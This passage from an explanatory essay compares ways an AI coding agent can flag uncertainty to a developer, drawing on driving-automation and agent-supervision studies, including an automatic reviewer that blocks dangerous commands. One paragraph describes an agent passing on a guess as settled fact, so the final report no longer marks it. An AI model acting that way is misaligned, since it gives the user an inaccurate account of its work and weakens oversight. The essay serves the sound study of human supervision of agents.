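The more likely an agent is to be wrong, the more worthwhile it is for the agent to ask the user a question. If the question interrupts the user for 5 minutes and could prevent 20 minutes of repairs, asking is better than only marking the uncertainty when the chance of error is above 25 per cent, because the expected saving is then more than 5 minutes.

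**The status panel** also has the sampling problem, in a milder form. If she looks every five minutes, she learns of a change two and a half minutes late on average. That delay would make the panel useless in a car, but here it means only a little work to redo. She may well miss the reading, although the table assumes that she notices it and works out what it refers to. Two drivers missed Large and colleagues' health bar after days of meaningless changes. If readings halfway through a coding job predict failure as poorly as they did on Li and colleagues' research questions, she would soon learn to ignore the panel too. A light or a sound would save her from having to check the panel, as the light strip did for drivers, but it would also interrupt her for every false alarm.

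**Marks in the final report** reach her when she has finished her own work and is already looking at the result. The agent's stated confidence is also most informative at that point, at least on research questions. The main drawback is that she learns of the uncertainty after the agent has built on its choice. The driving results on gaze have little bearing on this case, which is closer to a chat answer. For chat answers, the step scores tested by Villavicencio and colleagues reduced checking without making people more accurate. The best guidance from the driving discussion is to put a mark where she will use the information, beside the refund code.

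The agent also has to keep the mark at each step until the final report. If one step passes on "refunds go to the bank card" without recording that this was a guess, later steps may treat it as settled, a problem that *LProp* (2026) describes. The report would then not mark it as a guess.

**A question at the uncertain step** does not require her to monitor anything. It resembles Gerber and colleagues' interruptions, except that the agent can wait or do another part of the job while she finishes her paragraph. Interruptions that people could put off worked best overall in McFarlane's experiment. A participant in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) asked for much the same thing, "a clearly defined signal" of when a person should step in.

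Ten such questions would take more than an hour, and she might start to answer them the way people answer permission prompts. The agent therefore has to ask rarely, and only about things she can decide. Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent can do this, but it might manage even if it can't predict whether the whole job will succeed, because it can sometimes find a gap in her instructions by reading them.

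### Whether driving is too different to be useful

There is a strong case for ignoring the driving studies when designing AI agents, and designers might learn more by studying agents directly. A driver has seconds to act, risks her life and cannot safely pause the vehicle. A developer can pause the agent, undo most of its work, run it again or ask it to explain a choice. She can also leave much of the supervision to another AI system, which in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

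The seven-second takeover and the 12 per cent of gaze directed at the heartbeat don't apply to a status panel. Safer takeovers, the most valuable driving result, may not carry over either, because they depended on drivers learning something useful when they looked up.

But the sampling trade-off also applies outside driving. It remains even with an automatic reviewer, because some decisions still have to go back to the user. For example, when Anthropic's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user has to judge work she may not have been watching.

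Driving researchers have also measured things that the agent studies described here have not, such as where people look with and without an uncertainty display and how soon they react when it changes. None of these agent studies compared, on the same task, a status panel, marks in the final report and a question at the uncertain step. Until one does, the driving results are useful mainly for choosing what to test, and they suggest testing first a question that the user can answer when she is ready.
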